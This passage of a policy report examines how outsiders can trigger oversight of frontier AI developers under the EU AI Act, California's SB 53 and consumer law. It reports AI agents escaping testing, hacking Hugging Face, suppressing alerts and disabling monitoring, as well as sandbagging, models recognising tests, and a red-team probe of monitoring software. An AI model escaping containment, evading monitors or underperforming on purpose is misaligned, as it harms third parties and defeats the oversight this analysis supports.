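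An ordinary chatbot user could therefore trigger a full inspection of the company that makes the chatbot. But officials can enter only premises in the European Union. They could search a Californian company's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where most of the relevant staff and records are likely to be.

Such an inspection can also enforce only a limited set of rules for now. The AI Office can act against banned practices and against chatbots whose users are not told they are dealing with an AI. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027. The researcher in Lisbon could complain about a chatbot presented as human, but still not about an untested ability to plan break-ins.

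A complaint made first to a national authority can still reach the AI Office. If the authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, it can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

### How outside evidence can reach the scientific panel

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets only the scientific panel send the AI Office a qualified alert. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground matters if a company has wrongly treated its model as an ordinary one, because the duty to test for large-scale harm applies only to models with systemic risk.

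An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include information that the experts gathered themselves, which could include evidence from outsiders. The experts' names and CVs are public, so the researcher in Lisbon could write to one of them or publish her findings and hope that one reads them. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. But the rules do not give the public an address to write to or a right to a reply, and they do not require the AI Office to show the panel the complaints that the Office receives.

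Outsiders could also give evidence at a hearing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which created the panel, allows the panel to hold hearings on particular themes with people who have an interest in the matter. If at least three members request a hearing, the panel's chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. The secretariat publishes the participants and conclusions, so a hearing would suit an academic with a paper to present but not someone whose business depends on the company they are criticising.

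| | Public complaint (Article 85) | Downstream provider's complaint (Article 89) | Qualified alert (Article 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone with grounds | A business whose AI system contains the model | A majority of the scientific panel |
| Subject | AI systems | A developer's breach of the rules on models | A model that may pose an EU-wide risk or belong in the systemic-risk class |
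| Who receives it | A national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office | The AI Office |
| What must happen next | The authority takes it into account | The Commission examines it | The AI Office acts or closes the alert within two weeks of receiving it complete |
| Can it lead to a search of premises? | Yes | No | No |

### The experts and their votes

The Commission appointed the 60 experts, most of them academics, on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair.

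During their terms, members cannot work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise it, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

These rules cover ties to companies but not to the Commission. Alessandro Abate, for example, is a member of the panel and also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. One member out of 60 can hardly decide a vote, but the panel also depends on the Commission for support and pay. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission pays members only for tasks that the office has requested. Experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently not be paid.

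The panel must also include at least one expert from each EU country, if a qualified person applies, and no more than three from any one country. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the field was too young for every small country to have a suitable specialist. Zenner feared another group of generalists and wanted people who had tested advanced models themselves. The rules allow the Commission to relax the quotas if it could not otherwise cover the necessary expertise.

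A qualified alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members:

60 / 2 = 30, so at least 31 must agree

The AI panel needs 31 votes to send a warning, so an expert who does not vote has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel's own rules could soften this by allowing a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Even so, an outsider would find it hard to persuade 31 scientists from many fields that a model is dangerous. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, requires 31 votes to stop an inspection.

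The panel can ask for a company's documents before it votes. One third of the members must agree:

60 / 3 = 20

The request has to come from a rapporteur, the member whom the Commission appoints to lead a particular task. A group of experts who began an alert themselves would therefore need the Commission's cooperation to see any company records. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission demands the documents from the company.

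Only the rapporteur and two other members can read what the company sends. The other 57 would have to vote largely on what those three could tell them without revealing secrets. This protects the company but weakens the check that a large panel is supposed to provide.

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can pause this deadline by asking the panel for more information. The office must give reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert. The experts' warning is therefore only advice, as Bengt Gerdin's report on Paolo Macchiarini was, but a public authority decides what to do with it, rather than the institution under suspicion.

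### How the Commission examines a model

The AI Act gives the Commission three kinds of power over models, and it does not need an alert to use them:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert.
- Article 93 lets it require the company to follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

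These articles let officials examine a model in great depth, but none lets them enter a building, so they cannot go to the developer's offices and ask an engineer what the internal tests showed.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine the model's answers) and the computers that run it. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. They can have as much access as the company's employees, and the company must not impose technical limits that would spoil the evaluation.

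Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains why this access matters. METR had limited access when it tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, and warned that its methods would not reliably detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A tester who can examine the model's internal workings is more likely to detect sandbagging.

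The Commission can also require the company to turn off any logging of the evaluators' work, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. If a company could watch the tests, it might adjust the model to pass them. This partly reverses the managed access of chemical inspections, because here the inspectors can hide their methods from the company.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through an ordinary tender. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious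 doubt or if they fail to protect secrets.

### Orders and fines

If the Commission concludes that a company has probably broken the rules, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also see the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and an infringement must seem likely at first sight.

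Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules on models intentionally or negligently. A company can also be fined for ignoring a demand for documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

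0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of its annual sales.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. That seems likely for a company whose revenue depends on one or two models.

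### The Future of Life Institute's criticisms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, commented on a draft of the evaluation rules in April 2026. Uuk, who wrote its response, welcomed the broad access, the power over logging and the interim measures, but asked for seven changes. The final text adopts only parts of them.

Uuk was most concerned that developers could learn who had complained about them. A business that builds on a model often cannot survive without it. If the developer learns that the business has complained, it could raise the price, slow down the service or end the contract. Uuk wanted the complainant's identity to be confidential by default, and disclosed only after the Commission had weighed the interests on both sides and given its reasons.

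The final regulation contains no such rule. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, and a complainant can ask it to treat parts of a document as confidential. But anyone who voluntarily supplies documents is taken to agree that the accused company may get access to them under the regulation's rules. As with OSHA complaints, a description of the fault could also reveal who complained. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was not designed to stop a developer from cutting off a business customer.

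The regulation does give these complainants one right, which applies only if the Commission opened proceedings because of their complaint. The Commission must then hear their views before it closes the proceedings without a decision against the company.

Uuk also found the rules on experts' independence too weak. The European Medicines Agency excludes people who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare five years of interests. The draft mainly covered contracts over 12 months and did not mention research grants, free computing power or seats on advisory boards, all of which can make an expert dependent on a company.

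Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from an AI company until August 2028, because few people outside the industry know how to test these models. After that, a conflict of interest with any such company in the previous 12 months would exclude them. Evaluators would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment before taking a job with an AI company.

The final text requires experts to declare their interests, a requirement Uuk said the draft lacked. The declaration also covers close relatives. The text lets the Commission dismiss an expert who is no longer independent, but it sets no waiting period before an expert joins an AI company, and it still leaves the Commission to decide how much a recent contract matters. The declarations of experts from outside the scientific panel do not have to be public.

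The final text changed little about publication. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, without trade secrets, and to let researchers and campaign groups submit evidence during proceedings. The regulation requires neither. The Digital Omnibus does require the AI Office to publish its decisions against the makers of AI systems, so the public may learn more about cases such as a badly labelled chatbot than about cases involving a dangerous model.

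There is a similar gap in the penalties. Uuk pointed out that the draft referred to periodic penalty payments, which grow every day until a company obeys, without saying when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation has the same omission. For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus allows daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day:

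0.05 × (€20 billion / 365) = €2.74 million

Uuk's remaining requests had limited success. The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation. It still provides for interim measures only before proceedings open, and does not explicitly extend them to models already on sale. It also does not explicitly guarantee access to versions of a model without safety training, which can reveal abilities that don't show in the public version. An evaluator with the weights could undo some of that training, but this takes time and skill.

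### The companies' side

AI companies have reasonable grounds for objecting to these powers too. Their most serious worry is probably theft, because a model's weights can be worth billions of euros and a stolen copy cannot be recovered. Companies keep logs partly to catch thieves, so an order to switch off logging could keep a company from detecting theft while outsiders are using its most valuable files. The regulation requires experts to maintain security measures and keep secrets, but it does not specify how strong the measures must be. Running the evaluation on the company's own computers, with logs that only the Commission could read, would reduce the risk of theft without showing the company the tests.

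A company might also argue that the Commission has given itself more power than the AI Act allows. The Act mentions access through ordinary software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Uuk considers the regulation's longer list a useful clarification, but a company could argue that access to weights and employee-level access go beyond the Act. The argument seems stronger against interim measures, which the Act's own articles on models do not mention. An EU court would have to settle this, and until then a company that refuses access on these grounds risks a fine.

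Interim measures may also be unfair to companies, because the regulation sets no limit on how long they can last and does not guarantee the company a hearing first. A wrong order could keep a harmless model off the market for months while competitors sold theirs. But if the danger were real, holding a hearing of several weeks first would defeat the purpose of the order. A short time limit, with a hearing soon after the order, would address much of this concern.

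The field is so small that the best-qualified expert to test a model may have worked for a competitor of its developer. The regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any AI company, and it allows the developer to object. But an objection can end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Few developers could prove this, because they cannot see the expert's contracts.

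Companies may also find it hard to defend themselves. They cannot see the Commission's file until they receive its preliminary findings. Even then, only named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in full, while the company's own engineers get a redacted version. This protects other companies and complainants, but it keeps some evidence from the people best able to spot technical mistakes in it. Companies get at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission should probably allow more time in complicated cases.

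A downstream provider might complain to gain an advantage in a price dispute. The requirement to give reasons and a signature should discourage some of these complaints. A complaint made for this reason may still be true, and the AI Office can check it by asking the developer for the relevant documents.

### What the EU has done so far

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak's report appeared on 26 August, so the Commission must have sent at least some by then.

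Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, testing by independent outsiders, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

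Neither set seems to have started with a complaint. Anyone who looks for a summary can see that it is missing, and the safety questions came after companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The Commission does not publish how many complaints its new channels have received, so it is too early to say whether they work.

The scientific panel held its first meeting before enforcement began. On 9 October it held a special meeting about AI that improves itself, how well people can monitor models, and incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, describes this meeting but mentions no qualified alert. The panel may have sent one privately, since the rules do not clearly require it to publish alerts. There is also no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model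 under Article 92 or fined a developer.

The AI Office may not have enough people to do much more. It had about 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

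## Complaints against AI developers in the United States

An outsider who complains about a frontier developer in the United States usually has to persuade a state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer and normally the enforcer of its consumer laws, to act. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has unusual influence because OpenAI has its headquarters in his state. He can act under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, or under much older laws that apply to every business. He sued OpenAI under the older laws in November 2026.

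### What SB 53 offers an outsider

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An outsider who notices that a developer is not following its framework can report it to the state's Attorney General.

The law also created a channel for frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The office is required to review only the developers' reports.

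Few outsiders will have anything to report, because most of the law's definition requires actual harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but only the developer is likely to notice such deception.

Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, that is 0.2% of a year's sales:

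1 / 500 = 0.2%

The European Union could fine a company of about that size 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. SB 53 also does not let outsiders sue if the authorities fail to act on their complaints, whereas a relator (a private person who sues on the government's behalf) can usually continue a False Claims Act case without the government.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). Its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. An expert told the magazine that a stronger law might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

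New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred, compared with California's 15 days. They can be fined up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Outsiders still cannot sue under the Act, so they will have to persuade New York's Attorney General to act.

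### The Midas Project's accusation

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

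OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI may have interpreted its framework correctly. But it clarified the rule only when it released a model that depended on the clarification, so outsiders could not object beforehand. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, it could omit the safeguards only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Outsiders could test the released model for such autonomy, but they could not see the internal tests the company relied on.

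The EU has a scientific panel that could examine such a question, but SB 53 leaves it to the Attorney General's staff and, if they sue, to a judge. The law does not require the Attorney General to answer a complaint, so an outsider who files one may never learn whether the state's lawyers agreed with the company or had no time to review the complaint.

This dispute also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. California could counter this by setting minimum standards for the wording. A court could interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

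### Complaints under charity law

Outsiders have also used charity law against OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, they asked California's Attorney General to act, saying OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. They noted that the Attorney General must ensure that charitable assets serve their purpose. This duty gave them a stronger basis for demanding action than SB 53 gives someone who reports a broken safety promise.

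In October 2025, after investigating for a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had obtained concessions from OpenAI over its plan to restructure. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the company would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and remain in California. The binding agreement also required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. It is unclear how much the outsiders' petition contributed to these concessions.

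The EyesOnOpenAI coalition later asked Attorney General Bonta to revisit the agreement. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, it urged him to examine whether OpenAI's nonprofit foundation was keeping its commitments and providing independent oversight. Outsiders cannot attend the safety committee's meetings or read its reviews, so the coalition needed Bonta to find out whether the committee was doing its job.

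### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The matter reached a court four months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
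| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible |
| August | Outside evaluators, including METR and Redwood Research, published reports; 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI |
| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena |
| September | California announced a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California served a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sued five AI developers |
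| 16 November | California sued OpenAI |

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Hugging Face could see the damage on its own servers and had the skill to recognise an attack. A small charity or a local library might not have noticed it. An OpenAI agent had already got into an Australian government health portal in June, but the news reports about it date from late September.

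The case then moved quickly, largely because OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. Nobody had to spend months establishing who had attacked Hugging Face, whereas an expert panel may need that long when a scientist denies having altered an image. The remaining questions were what OpenAI had known beforehand, how many similar incidents there were, and whether the company had broken any law.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, when the agents had escaped during internal testing. This matters because consumer laws most naturally apply to what a company sells. Alabama's subpoena, described in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), focused on OpenAI's oversight and safeguards.

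California's subpoena covered other security incidents as well as the attack on Hugging Face. When announcing it, California Attorney General Bonta invited anyone with information about such incidents to report it through his office's website. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that his office repeated the invitation after filing the suit. Complaints from outsiders and employees can therefore still contribute to a case that is already in court, and employees who complain have whatever protection the whistleblower laws provide.

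### California's allegations

The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards and misleading the public about this. It says the company puts protections on its released models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. A company may need to test a model without protections to find out what it can do, so the state's case depends more on whether the test environment and the people watching it were good enough to replace them.

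California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. The state says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's later admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

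The state lists other targets, including databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that OpenAI itself reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how many incidents its monitoring missed.

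As with internal reports at other companies, treating a high count as proof of negligence would discourage companies from counting. But OpenAI gave this number to a state that was already investigating it, and California says it still has not received details of all the incidents the company knows about.

Much of the argument will probably be about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The company called the incident "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also said it felt unprecedented, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state answers that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew these models could attack computer systems.

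A general warning does not show that OpenAI expected this attack, so evidence from the preceding weeks matters more. If its staff knew that agents had escaped and continued the tests anyway, the state has a strong case. If they learned of the earlier escapes only after this attack, the state would have to argue that they should have noticed, which requires a standard for reasonable monitoring. The June intrusion in Australia does not show when staff knew, because the state says OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face.

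The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it thinks are true but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on them. Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter of 22 November, which Reuters covered in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since July, and had also created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI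 over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's models reportedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has also told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use written instructions to restrain them.

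But a widespread failing can still be unlawful, and an attorney general with limited staff has to start with one company. OpenAI was an obvious choice because it had admitted responsibility for the most serious known attack. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The objection would become stronger if California took no action over similar incidents at other developers.

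California also had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. In budget projections, this money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta had secured OpenAI's promise to stay in California. The state was in a position like that of a university investigating its most successful professor, but it did sue.

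### Why California used older laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke this law by making misleading claims about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It supports this claim by arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

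These laws suit the case better than SB 53. SB 53 does not set a security standard for test environments, so a company with a weak framework could follow that framework fully and still run dangerous tests. The attack on Hugging Face also caused no known injury, so it may not have been a critical safety incident under most of SB 53's definition.

The older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53 provides for financial penalties, but under the older laws the state is asking a judge to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

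The fines are less impressive. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, and found both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A judge could instead count every misleading statement, or every customer who received one, which might make the fine much larger. Even then, the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

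California may still be relying partly on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of another law can support a claim under it. The accusation that OpenAI ignored its own policies could also amount to a violation of SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its published framework, but only if those policies were part of that framework.

The disadvantage of general laws is that they contain little about AI. A judge will have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring without an existing technical standard, and OpenAI can argue that it could not have known what the law required. The state can reply that no company needs a technical standard to know that its tests should not break into other people's computers. Both arguments have some force, so a court would probably find it easier to condemn the attack than to decide how to make the laboratory safer.

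Other states have also used general laws, but mainly to protect users of ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes allegations that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

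Those cases resemble ordinary consumer disputes, because the people harmed had used the product. Hugging Face complained that OpenAI's tests had reached its servers, and it would have had the same complaint if OpenAI had never sold anything. The nuisance claim fits that complaint better than a misleading advertising claim would. Bonta seems to recognise the limits of existing law, since in September he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general that urged Congress to regulate large AI models.

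### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX without waiting for the state to act. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI has about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help show that the companies knew about the risks, but not that any particular test was unlawful. A company could also fairly object that honest warnings should not count against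 it.

The nonprofits want a court order pausing further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in a Russian trade publication that cites MediaPost. A pause would go well beyond the monitoring and secure testing that California wants from OpenAI. A judge might hesitate to halt research at five companies based on a few general words in a business law, especially if the plaintiffs could not say exactly what would make it safe to resume.

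Private plaintiffs have fewer options than the state under the Unfair Competition Law. They can ask a court to stop a practice or to make the defendant return money it took from them, but they cannot collect civil penalties or damages. Since 2004, when California voters tightened the rule on standing (who may sue), private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The Attorney General does not have to show such a loss.

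In 2023, California's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can have standing if an unlawful practice threatens its mission and it spends its own resources responding. Worrying about AI is not in itself a financial loss. Staff time spent helping victims of AI attacks might qualify, but the cost of preparing the lawsuit would not. The nonprofits will probably have to show which work they did because of each company's conduct. Hugging Face could more easily prove a loss, but it is not a plaintiff.

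Standing may also explain why the nonprofits did not bring a nuisance claim. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in a special way, beyond the harm to everyone else. An earlier plaintiff did bring a nuisance claim in Hawaii. He explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted OpenAI to pause in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself called necessary, including restoring a promise to spend 20% of its resources on safety research.

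Anyone suing over a possible catastrophe faces a similar difficulty. An injury is easiest to prove after the catastrophe, when a court order can no longer prevent it. The nonprofits can cite the July attack as a real event, but four of their five defendants did not carry it out, so the nonprofits need evidence about each of the other four.

### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide investigation. Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. The commission can demand documents from companies in every state, so it is better placed than California to find out whether OpenAI's problems are typical. But it normally investigates in private, so an outsider who sends it evidence may hear nothing for a long time. It also usually must obtain an order against a company before fining it for deceptive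 conduct.

Federal law also makes hacking a crime, but a prosecutor would ordinarily have to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Intent would be hard to show if no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil case about poor safeguards avoids this problem because the state can argue that the company was responsible for letting the agents escape, whether or not anyone intended it.

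### What a subpoena can reveal

A subpoena can obtain records of what people knew at the time. If an OpenAI engineer warned a manager in early July that agents were escaping, the message may still exist and would be some of the best evidence in the case. An inspector who arrived in October would have seen the repaired test environment and might have learned little about the one that failed.

However, the company's lawyers find the documents, decide which ones match the request and redact parts of them. California says its subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. Even if every message was genuine, the state could not tell from them what OpenAI's staff had said to each other. The lawsuit came only 47 days after the September subpoena, which is not long for a large company to search its records, so the limited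 response may reflect slowness as well as resistance.

SB 53 gives no official the power to visit a company and choose what to inspect. During such a visit, an expert could select 20 test runs at random, check whether anyone had reviewed the alerts, and ask the engineer on duty what happens when an agent contacts an outside server. The company would have less time to prepare an answer, and the inspector might notice a fault that nobody had described in writing.

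The lawsuit may provide some of what the subpoenas did not. During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, California can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to force the company to hand over records. The state's rules also let a party ask to enter the other side's property to inspect or test something there. OpenAI could object, and a judge would probably limit access to its most valuable files, but the state's own experts might eventually see the systems.

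Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce both a fuller account of what happened and an order to improve safeguards. The account might not become public, since courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential. If OpenAI and the state settle early, California may have to decide what safeguards to demand before its experts have examined the old ones.

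## Independent assessors inside AI companies

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators employee-like access to an AI company. The attraction is that an assessor with a desk in the company's office can question its engineers the same day, whereas a state that sues the company may wait months to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI had each hosted an embedded assessment by the end of August 2026. Both companies agreed voluntarily, and neither assessment began with a formal complaint.

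### What outside testing misses

Outside evaluators can test whether a model is able to attack a computer network, but not whether anyone at the company would notice if it did so during an experiment.

To judge how well a company monitors its AI agents, an assessor has to know which agents the monitoring software watches, how reliably it flags harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags in time. A company could build a copy of these systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy. The real systems also change so often that the copy might soon be out of date.

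Assessors on site can also examine a model while the company is still training it, using saved versions called checkpoints. Bad behaviour may be visible at an earlier checkpoint but hidden by the last, because the model has stopped revealing its reasoning. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so an assessor who sees only the finished version could get a misleading result.

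Staff are another source of evidence. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell an assessor about concerns they have not raised with management. Because the assessor is always present, a visit doesn't reveal that someone has reported a problem, just as a routine inspection doesn't. But assessors may have to use company laptops and messaging systems, and a company that logs their activity could work out whom they have been talking to, which may keep some staff silent.

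### The review at Anthropic

In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses that nobody had identified before. Charnock and colleagues report that, according to METR, one of these would have been very difficult to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another problem less than 24 hours after METR discovered it.

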